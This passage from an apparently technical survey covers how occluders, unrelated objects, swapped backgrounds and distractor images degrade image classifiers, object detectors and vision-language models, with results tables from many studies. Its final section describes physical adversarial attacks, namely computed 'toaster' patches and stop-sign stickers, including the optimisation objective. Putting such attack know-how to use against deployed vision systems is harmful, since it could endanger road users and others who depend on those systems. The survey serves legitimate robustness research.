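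The full method had an AUC 23.7 points higher than a classifier fine-tuned only on unobstructed cars, and 18.5 points higher than one fine-tuned on cars behind vegetation. Both the grey paint and the choice of classifier contributed to the gains.

The method finds the occluder less reliably as more of the object is covered, which is when it is most needed. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hidden pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen visible one. Guessing would give 50%.

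| Cover | Vegetation | Smoke | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| 60% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| 80% | 66.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

At 80% cover, the scores for rubble are not much better than guessing. For vegetation at that level, a rival method prompted with the word "vegetation" scores higher, at 73.9%. The method can also misestimate the hidden share. If hidden pixels score 0.8 on average and visible ones 0.2, it estimates 90% cover as 74% and picks a classifier meant for lighter cover.

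All the occluders in these tests were cut-outs pasted onto photographs, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a car parked behind a real hedge. The method also needs clean reference pictures of the objects it has to recognise.

### Fine specks and solid blocks

Occluders of the same colour can differ greatly in how much they harm classification. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine pretrained CLIP models on photographs of 18 classes of military vehicle, with roughly 30 test photographs per class. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes.

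The researchers hid between 0% and 100% of each picture, in steps of 5%, using five patterns:

- **Slide:** a solid area that grows from left to right
- **Bars:** six evenly spaced vertical bars
- **Grid:** random cells of a 10 by 10 grid
- **Rain:** near-vertical streaks
- **Snow:** dots one to three pixels wide

Every pattern was the same mid-grey. The table shows the clean accuracy of six models and their NAUC for each pattern. (The NAUC formula as printed in the paper adds up n intervals but divides by n − 1, which would give a model with constant accuracy slightly more than 100%.)

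| Model and parameters | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA-L, 304 million | 55.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 76.0% |
| CLIPA-H, 632 million | 65.2% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| CLIPA-G, 1.85 billion | 68.5% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| PE-Core-B, 90 million | 70.5% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 68.9% |
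| PE-Core-L, 320 million | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| PE-Core-G, 1.88 billion | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 80.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |

Snow and rain reduced every model's accuracy the most. At about 80% cover, PE-Core-L lost 21.6 points of accuracy when bars hid the object and 60.2 points when rain did.

The size of the pieces probably explains much of this gap. A filter three pixels wide responds normally only if all nine pixels beneath it are visible. If each pixel is hidden independently with a probability of one half, only 1 filter position in 512 stays intact, compared with nearly half when a solid block hides half the picture. The grid's cells are also scattered, but each is about 22 pixels wide, so about 46% of the positions stay intact at 50% cover. The grid's NAUC is accordingly much closer to those of the solid patterns than to those of snow and rain. Fine grey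 specks also form their own texture, unlike a solid grey area.

Larger models usually kept more of their accuracy. The average NAUC over the five patterns rose from 65.1% to 72.0% in the CLIPA family and from 56.0% to 76.6% in the PE-Core family. Sharper input may explain some of this gain, because the smallest model in each family takes pictures 224 pixels wide and the largest takes 336 or 448. Training also matters, since PE-Core-L and CLIPA-G take input of the same size and have almost the same average NAUC, although CLIPA-G has nearly six times as many parameters. For the slide pattern, size made little difference above 300 million parameters, probably because no model can recognise a vehicle once the grey area has covered it.

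Fine-tuning shows that the normalised measure can be misleading. When van Woerden and colleagues trained all of CLIPA-L's weights on 16 pictures per class, its clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 93.3%, but its NAUC for snow fell from 54.0% to 44.5%. Multiplying each NAUC by the corresponding clean accuracy gives the plain AUC, which rose from 30.0% to 41.5%. The fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow.

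Training only the final layer gave a worse trade-off. It raised clean accuracy to 84.0%, but the plain AUC for snow stayed at about 30%. With 30% of the picture hidden, this version classified 43.1% of the vehicles correctly, down from 49.1% before training.

### Why a transformer can lose half its patches

The best-known evidence that transformers tolerate missing regions comes from Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided each ImageNet picture into 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, still classified 70% of the pictures correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches blacked out.

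Attention can give blacked-out patches little weight because its weights depend on what the patches contain. Suppose 98 patches are visible and 98 are black, and each visible patch gets an attention score of 3 while each black one gets 0. Softmax then gives each visible patch e³, or about 20, times the weight of a black one, so the black patches together receive about 5% of the weight. A network that averages over all positions would give them half. Naseer and colleagues found that the early layers of DeiT-B attended to the whole picture, while its later layers concentrated on the visible patches.

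As a result, the transformers' final features changed much less than ResNet-50's. The correlation between the features of the original and the half-black picture was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. The transformers also kept more of their accuracy than ResNet-50 when the researchers shuffled the patches, so knowing where each patch belongs seems to matter little.

Missing information explains only part of ResNet-50's collapse. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black square of 224 by 224. The black area filled two thirds of the input but hid no part of the object. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these pictures correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Shrinking the pictures removed the same fine detail for both networks, so the black area itself must have caused much of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy.

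*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives this effect its name. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so an experimenter who removes part of a picture has to fill the gap, and the network computes features from the fill. In one of the paper's examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm with missing squares as a crossword puzzle. With a transformer, the experimenter can avoid the problem entirely by deleting the vectors of the hidden patches instead of blackening the patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows pictures that transformers classified correctly after such a deletion, while ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. When a real object such as a tree blocks the view, something has to identify the patches it covers before their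 vectors can be deleted.

Later comparisons were more favourable to convolutional networks. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about a quarter of the picture with horizontal lines that were black or blended with the object or the background. Older convolutional networks did much better with blended lines than with black ones. The colour made little difference for transformers or for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. ConvNeXt was also about as robust as the transformers, so a network can tolerate occlusion without attention.

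A transformer architecture still seems to help against fine specks such as snow. In the vehicle study, two of the original CLIP models, a ResNet and a transformer, both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%. Their NAUCs for the slide pattern were similar, at 72.2% for the ResNet and 74.8% for the transformer, but for snow they were 38.2% and 60.0%.

The transformers' advantage shrank considerably when Naseer and colleagues removed squares from a coarse 4 by 4 grid, presumably because squares that large can hide every recognisable part of an object. Removing half of the individual pixels generally hurt the networks more than removing half of the patches, as with the specks in the vehicle study.

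### People and models behind the same occluders

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) tested people and models on the same task. Models that can compete with people on unobstructed objects were less robust than people when very little of the object was visible. Models that coped with uniform masks were also not necessarily robust to real occluders, which is consistent with how the textured cut-outs later affected the car classifier.

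*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw and Luzi, 2024) compared newer networks with human participants on real and artificial occluders, including diffuse ones. Gijzen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks but still lose accuracy when objects are behind strong or structured occluders.

VLMs also had trouble understanding occlusion itself. In *Beyond the Visible* (August 2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues asked 22 models questions about occlusion in pictures, and the models did significantly worse than people. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning closed the gap. The test does not cover the newest models.

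### Correct answers about blacked-out pictures

VLMs look very robust on other question sets. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) blackened the top half of each picture, or the top half and the bottom-left quarter, and asked seven open-weight models the usual questions. POPE's questions are about whether a certain object is in the picture, while A-OKVQA and MME cover a wider range. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B. The last column is the accuracy lost when three quarters of the picture is black, divided by the benefit of seeing, as in the relative corruption error described earlier.

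| Question set | Clean | Half black | Three quarters black | All black | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 87% | 81% | 50% | 33% |
| A-OKVQA | 90% | 79% | 72% | 51% | 46% |
| MME | 92% | 86% | 81% | 54% | 29% |

The other six models had similar results on POPE, with accuracies of 85% to 89% at half black and 76% to 80% at three quarters black. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores about 50%. Accuracy therefore needs to be split by the correct answer. When three quarters of the picture was black, Qwen3-VL-8B had an overall accuracy of 77%. It still answered 96% of the "no" questions correctly, but its score on the "yes" questions fell from 95% to 58%. These figures come from a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it, and no model chose it more than 9% of the time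 at this level of black.

Blackening half of a picture may also leave the object being asked about fully visible, so the share of black pixels is a poor measure of difficulty. Lan and colleagues therefore blackened only the object in pictures where the correct answer had been "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 90% of cases, compared with 96% before. Blackening a whole rectangle around the object reduced this to 74%.

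The researchers interpret the remaining "yes" answers as a sign that the models rely on the rest of the scene. That is plausible, but a black shape with the exact outline of a baseball glove is good evidence of a glove, and a person might well answer "yes" too. In a clearer test, they used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer was clearly "no". Six models still claimed to find the original object in 27% to 63% of the pictures.

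Counting right answers can also leave out damage too small to change the answer. On the "yes" questions, the average margin of "yes" over "no" was 4.56 for clean pictures. It fell to 2.20 when only the object was blacked out and to 1.14 when the whole rectangle was blacked out. Most answers stayed the same, but a little more contamination would have changed many of them.

The effect of removing image information depends on the stage at which it is removed. Deleting three quarters of the image vectors just before they reach the language model lowered the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B by about 3 points, while blackening three quarters of the pixels lowered it by 18 points. Attention has already mixed information from the whole picture into each vector by the time it reaches the language model, so deleting vectors at that stage does not simulate an object hidden from the camera.

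## Unrelated objects and backgrounds in the picture

A nearby object or the background can change a model's answer even when the object to be recognised is fully visible. That object's pixels stay the same, but the model combines evidence from them with evidence from the rest of the picture.

### How an object that hides nothing changes the answer

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, average their last features over the whole image before computing class scores. Suppose these features form a 7 by 7 grid, and a cat fills 10 of the 49 positions. Each of the ten gives "cat" a score of 5, so the average for "cat" is 1.02, while the average for "chair" is 0. If a chair is then placed next to the cat and fills 15 other positions, each with a "chair" score of 4, the average for "chair" rises to 1.22. The lead of "cat" over "chair" falls from 1.02 to −0.20, although the scores at the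 cat's ten positions have not changed.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that, in real classifiers, reading the class scores position by position recovered valid labels that the average had suppressed, a gain of 1.2 to 7.1 percentage points depending on the network. Some gain is expected because reading many positions gives more chances to find a valid label.

Features from different objects also mix before any averaging, because each later feature in a convolutional network is computed from a large part of the picture. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) points out that this happens even in models that crop the object's region from the feature map.

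Learned associations are another route. If most training pictures of fish show water, a network can learn to treat water as evidence for "fish", and a bird photographed over a lake then gets some of that evidence too. (A later section explains how networks learn such background features.)

In a transformer, an unrelated object can also draw attention away from the relevant one. In the earlier example, a visible patch has an attention score of 3 and a black patch has a score of 0. If the relevant object fills 20 patches and 30 patches are black, the black patches receive only about 7% of the attention. If an unrelated object fills those 30 patches instead and also scores 3, it receives 60%.

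### The elephant in the room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed these effects in *The Elephant in the Room* using object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, name it and give a confidence score. The researchers picked random pairs of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into the other and moved it across the scene in steps of ten pixels. A typical pair produced about a thousand test pictures that differed only in the position of the pasted object.

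The paper takes its title from an example in which an elephant was added to a picture of a living room. One of the strongest detectors of the time missed the elephant in many positions, and the detector's confidence changed sharply from one position to another. In one position it labeled the elephant a chair. The elephant also changed the detection of other objects, including some that it did not overlap. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it labeled a chair a couch.

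To measure these changes in 29 pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues matched the boxes found before and after the transplant. A pair had to have the same class, and its overlap counted from 0 to 1. The score for a picture was

S = (sum of the overlaps) / max(boxes afterwards − 1, boxes before)

where the −1 allows for the transplanted object's own box. A location counted as affected if S fell below a threshold. (The caption of their results describes the threshold as a minimum overlap for each pair instead.)

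| Locations counted | S below 0.5 | S below 0.7 | S below 0.95 | S below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| At most 20% of any object covered | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No object covered | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

In a scene with four objects, losing one detection lowers S to 0.75, which counts as a change at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.7. At 0.99, moving the edge of a box by a pixel or two can count as a change. When the transplanted object covered nothing, an object was therefore probably lost, renamed or falsely added at between 4.5% and 9% of locations. Most of the changes in the first row involved some occlusion.

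The detectors' training pictures may never have included an elephant in a living room, but copying an object to another place in its own picture caused similar errors. For example, the detectors labelled a cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television.

Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Pasted objects have unnaturally abrupt edges, and pooling makes a network sensitive to small shifts. Detectors also propose many overlapping boxes and discard those that overlap a more confident one. If the elephant partly hides an object, the detector may lose that object's box and keep another that it would otherwise have discarded, which can lead to further changes. This last explanation depends on occlusion, so it does not easily account for the last row of the table.

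They consider feature interference the most likely root cause, meaning that the features used for one box include information from pixels that do not belong to the object. They demonstrated this with a picture in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat a zebra, and they left the cat's own pixels unchanged throughout. Blackening everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blackened the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". One picture does not establish how common such errors are.

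### Newer detectors in new surroundings

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) describes a related test of five detectors, including the recent YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE. The researchers moved single objects within their original COCO pictures and filled the holes with matching background, or placed the objects in front of new scenes. Their main results concern the altered object, so they do not show whether newer detectors still miss other, unaltered objects in the picture.

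Moving an object did little harm. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, stayed at 94% of its original value on average. New photographic backgrounds did more harm, raising the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Average precision fell to between 78% and 93% of its original value. Such relative increases in missed objects can look larger than they are, because a 227% rise would take a detector from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing about 16.

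The detectors mostly failed by proposing no suitable box, rather than by giving a suitable box low confidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked the new backgrounds by how often the object occurs in such scenes compared with chance. In the least typical fifth, the share of objects with at least one well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, but the confidence in the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. The share of objects with a well-placed box fell least in moderately typical scenes, by 3.6%, and fell by 9.9% in the most typical ones. Their explanation for this larger drop is that a pasted object in a familiar scene can violate learned expectations about lighting, size or position.

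False detections became rarer, but this is weak evidence about the detectors because the researchers had selected backgrounds without detectable objects, which left less to detect falsely.

In unaltered COCO photographs, average precision was also 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least typical scenes than for those in the middle group. Pasting therefore cannot fully explain the drop, although objects in unusual places may also be smaller or harder to see.

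### Objects on swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves traces that could cause errors by themselves. To control for this, Xiao and colleagues made one version of the images with backgrounds from the object's own class and another with backgrounds from random classes. Both versions contain traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which the researchers call the BG-gap, comes from what the background shows.

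The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained on the original pictures needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly.

Deliberately chosen backgrounds caused far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, but some backgrounds worked on many different objects. One insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Its effect was much like that of a universal adversarial perturbation, although it was an ordinary photograph.

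More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, but later progress has been uneven. According to *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), transformers with advanced pretraining such as DINOv2 had larger gaps than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which selects the object's region and masks out the rest, reduced the gap to 2.4 points. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which trains an image network on pictures and captions, reports the smallest gap among the similar networks it compares, but it is still above 11 points.

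| Model | Original pictures | Background of the same class | Background of a random class | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 2020 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on nine classes, 2020 | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| LeVLJEPA, 2026 | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

The final layer of LeVLJEPA's classifier learned only from the nine-class pictures, so the second row is the closer comparison. The same-class version is needed because pasting alone lowered the ImageNet-trained network's score by 13.9 points (first row), more than twice as much as changing the background class did.

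### From a related background to an unrelated one

ImageNet-9 distinguishes only between matching and random backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) instead uses a continuous scale of distance between object classes. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and similar-looking classes tend to have similar vectors. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps and inserted objects from classes at different distances from the original class.

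Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models tested, including CLIP, by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and most dissimilar pairs. Six representative models also named the missing object's exact class from the empty background in 13.3% of cases on average, even though there were 1,000 classes to choose from.

The steady decline depends on the measure of distance. Distances based on a dictionary hierarchy or on CLIP's text features produced different curves, so the result concerns classes that look alike to a classifier, not relatedness in general. Accuracy rose with distance for a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP models on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and also found that the loss of accuracy depended strongly on the class, with broadly similar patterns across models.

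Bersch and colleagues then examined the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In some wrong answers, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the summary vector did not. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. This supports the idea that evidence gets lost when the model combines it. However, most of the decline with distance came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object, so better pooling alone would not solve the problem.

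### Distractor objects in questions to VLMs

The question given to a VLM tells it what to look for, which might help it ignore everything else. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* with a collection called Idis. They used an image generator to add one to four objects to each of 4,050 ImageNet-9 pictures without covering the original object, and people checked the results. The models had to say which of the nine classes best described the main object.

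The added objects were aligned, conflicting or irrelevant. A birdcage beside a bird is an aligned distractor because it suggests the correct answer, while a tyre is a conflicting one because it suggests "vehicle". A television is irrelevant to all nine classes.

Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that reason in text before answering became less accurate as the number of distractors grew. Conflicting objects lowered accuracy the most, and aligned ones lowered it little or not at all. This fits the account of learned associations, since clutter alone would have had a similar effect whatever it showed. Larger distractors also lowered accuracy more. In a separate test with pasted objects, accuracy fell from 96.1% with small objects to 94.0% with large ones for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and from 92.9% to 88.3% for R1-OneVision.

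The models did not reason longer when the task got harder. Qwen3-VL's average response shrank slightly, from 397 tokens (words or parts of words) with one distractor to 361 with four. By contrast, in a companion set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of irrelevant sentences in the written question from one to four lengthened the average reasoning from 2,558 to 3,181 words. Bae and colleagues suggest that a model keeps returning to and restating distracting text, whereas a distracting object changes what the model reads from the picture at the start.

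The content of the reasoning did change. Bae and colleagues used another language model to extract the visual details mentioned in each response. For Qwen3-VL with conflicting distractors, accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of these details belonged to distractors and close to zero when more than half did. This correlation could arise because a model that has already chosen "vehicle" then mentions tyres. To test whether the details affect the answer, the researchers blocked the final answer's attention to parts of the finished reasoning. Accuracy rose when they blocked the distractor details and fell when they blocked the real object's details, which shows that the written details at least partly influence the answer.

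Some of the errors may not be contamination. In one picture, a tyre was more prominent than the sea creature beside it, and a person might hesitate over which to name. The model compared the two as candidates for the "main object" before answering "vehicle".

Asking the models to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's features raised accuracy on Idis by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Bae and colleagues tried a similar instruction on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds.

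| Model | Matching background | Conflicting background | Conflicting, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 93.6% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 94.4% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 93.9% | 63.0% | 66.3% |

The instruction recovered only a small part of the loss. Over all the pictures, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.0 points, because two models became slightly less accurate on matching backgrounds. Three of the four models also reasoned at least 30% longer about conflicting backgrounds than about matching ones. The finding that visual distraction leaves reasoning length unchanged therefore applies to added objects but not to every misleading scene.

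### Distractions in reasoning problems

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions, mainly from mathematics and university subjects. Its test, Distract-Bench, contains 506 problems whose pictures include an added object, label or other detail that is true but irrelevant. Experts designed 100 examples, and GPT-5.5 and an image generator produced more in the same style. People then removed any problem in which the addition was implausible or changed the correct answer.

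| Model | Original picture | With distraction | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning models with a matching base model lost more than that base model, though the difference between the two Qwen3-VL models was only about 14 of the 506 problems. The same pairs had shown nearly equal losses under ordinary corruptions, so training a model to reason seems to add a weakness that doesn't show up in corruption tests. The test includes no closed model newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025.

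Models mentioned the distraction much more often in wrong answers than in correct ones (53.4% versus 9.1% for GPT-5). Sun and colleagues conclude that models often take the irrelevant detail as evidence and carry it through to the answer. That probably happens, but mentioning the detail does not prove that it affected the answer. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer that mentioned the distraction on about 11% of all problems, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so it would probably have got many of those problems wrong anyway.

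### Distractor images

A distractor can also be a separate image. Someone might give a VLM six photographs and ask about one of them. The unrelated objects are then in the other photographs, but the language model still processes all six together.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen et al., 2026) tested three open VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 9,052 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with one relevant image and up to five distractors, which were images that could not be used to answer it. One distractor lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and five lowered it by 13.3. Five plain black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss with five distractors came from what the images showed and the rest from the longer input.

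Distractor images can lead a model to use the wrong image, but they can also interfere with its answer when it picks the right one. Picking the wrong image was a serious problem for LLaVA-OneVision, which chose the relevant one in at most 34% of cases when there were five distractors. Qwen2.5-VL chose it in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the question set, but still lost 13.1 points of accuracy. Telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, while removing the other images after a correct choice restored full accuracy.

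To trace this interference through the model, Huynh and colleagues blocked selected attention connections in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL's 28-layer language model. They did this for questions that the model had answered correctly until five distractor images were added, and for questions that it had answered correctly throughout.

| Blocked connection | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
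| From distractor images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| From distractor images to text | 47% | 5% |
| From all earlier input to each image | 10% | 57% |
| From distractor images directly to the answer position | 3% | 2% |

Most of the repairable interference therefore passes through the text. In the middle layers, the vectors for the words of the question take in information from all the images, and the model then uses those vectors to produce the answer. Blocking the direct path to the answer has little effect because the contamination has already reached the question. The same block on all 28 layers repaired 57% of the errors, so other routes must account for the rest.

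Blocking requires knowing which images are irrelevant, which a model in use does not. Huynh and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on questions with zero to eight distractor images and added a penalty for changing its answer:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_N)

Here p₀ contains the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without distractors, and p_N contains those with N distractors. KL(p₀ ‖ p_N) is the sum of p₀ · ln(p₀/p_N) over the options. It is zero if the distractors don't change the probabilities, and 0.19 if they shift the probabilities of two options from 80:20 to 50:50. Training treats p₀ as fixed, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by making its answer without distractors worse.

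The next table gives the average results over the five question sets, with λ = 1. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No distractors | Five distractors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuned with distractor images | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
| Fine-tuned with the penalty added | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |

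The full method gained about 16 points with five distractors. Training with distractor images accounts for 12.7 of these and the penalty for 2.9. The penalty also raised accuracy by 2.8 points without distractors, so it made the model better at the questions but hardly changed how much accuracy it lost to distractors. Both fine-tuned versions attended less to distractor images in the middle layers, which fits the route found by blocking. The irrelevant images in these tests were mostly chosen at random, and images selected to resemble the relevant one could be harder to ignore.

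## Printed patches and misleading words placed in the scene

An attacker can do more damage with an object designed to cause errors than with ordinary objects like the tyres and televisions of the previous section. An attacker who places such an object in the scene does not alter the image file and cannot control how large the object appears or how the light falls on it. Experiments have caused errors this way with printed patterns computed from a network's gradients and with ordinary written words.

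### One patch for many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a small pattern that made image classifiers answer "toaster" almost regardless of what else was in the picture. The patch changes only the pixels it covers, but these can take any colour. For a target class y, the search looks for the patch p with the highest

average of log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))

where A pastes the patch into a picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average runs over many random pictures, locations and transformations.

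Averaging rules out patterns that work in only one position, and the logarithm heavily penalizes low probabilities. Suppose there are three equally common conditions. One patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in the first condition and 1% in the other two, so its average log probability is −3.07. Another gives 70% in all three, for an average of −0.36, so the search selects the second patch.

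Printing a patch changes its colours, and photographing it blurs its detail. A pattern that works at many sizes and angles cannot depend on exact pixel values, so it has a good chance of still working after these changes. In one demonstration, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch near the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

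The listed transformations did not include lighting or printer colours, however. The printed patch was less effective on a phone app whose network the researchers had not used, and worked there only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest that this may be because the printer could not reproduce some colours.

*Unadversarial Examples* (2020) provides separate evidence that computed patterns can still work after printing. It describes patches designed to help recognition. One of them, printed on an ordinary inkjet printer, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs of a toy racing car from 22% to 83%.

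### A patch and a plain card of the same size

A patch can add evidence for a class the attacker chooses, while a plain occluder can only hide evidence. In the previous section's grid of 49 feature positions, "cat" averaged 1.02. A grey card over three background positions would not change this average, and over three of the cat's ten positions it would lower it to 0.71. If a patch fills three background positions and gives "toaster" a score of 20 at each, "toaster" averages 1.22 and wins, although the cat is fully visible. The chair in the earlier example needed 15 positions to reach the same average.

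Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how classifiers are trained. Each training picture has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network must learn to find the most salient item, and a computed patch can be more salient than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) calls the result a "deep net toaster", which need not look like a toaster to people. A photograph of a real toaster, inserted in the same way, was much less effective than the patch.

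Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to label the patch "toaster" and everything else correctly, because detectors label each region separately. This is not guaranteed, since the transplanted elephant in the previous section sometimes changed the labels of objects it did not touch.

### The road-sign experiment

In the best-known outdoor test of printed patterns, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They optimised the pattern for its average effect across real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as simulated changes, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

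The researchers attacked two convolutional networks that they had trained. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN classified German signs and American stop signs with 95.7% accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. They counted an error only if the network had correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same position. In the drive-by tests, a phone on a car filmed the sign as the car approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and the network classified every tenth frame.

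| Alteration of the stop sign | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates count only misclassifications as the intended speed limit, not other errors. The 80% rate represents 12 successes from only 15 positions. LISA-CNN was also less confident in its wrong answers than the rates might suggest, giving the speed limit a probability of 37% to 79% in the stationary tests with abstract stickers.

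The researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the abstract stickers produced the wrong answer they intended in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Other wrong answers brought the total error rates to 90% and 100%.

A car must find a sign before classifying it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the experiment's pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because a detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern reaches the classifying step at varying positions and sizes, whereas cropping by hand removes most of this variation. They also point out that the attacked networks received pictures only 32 pixels wide, in which an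 attacker needs to change fewer pixels.

The stickers had been computed for other networks, though, so this tested how well the attack transferred to a detector, not the worst case. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method succeeded against YOLO.

### Tests on commercial cars

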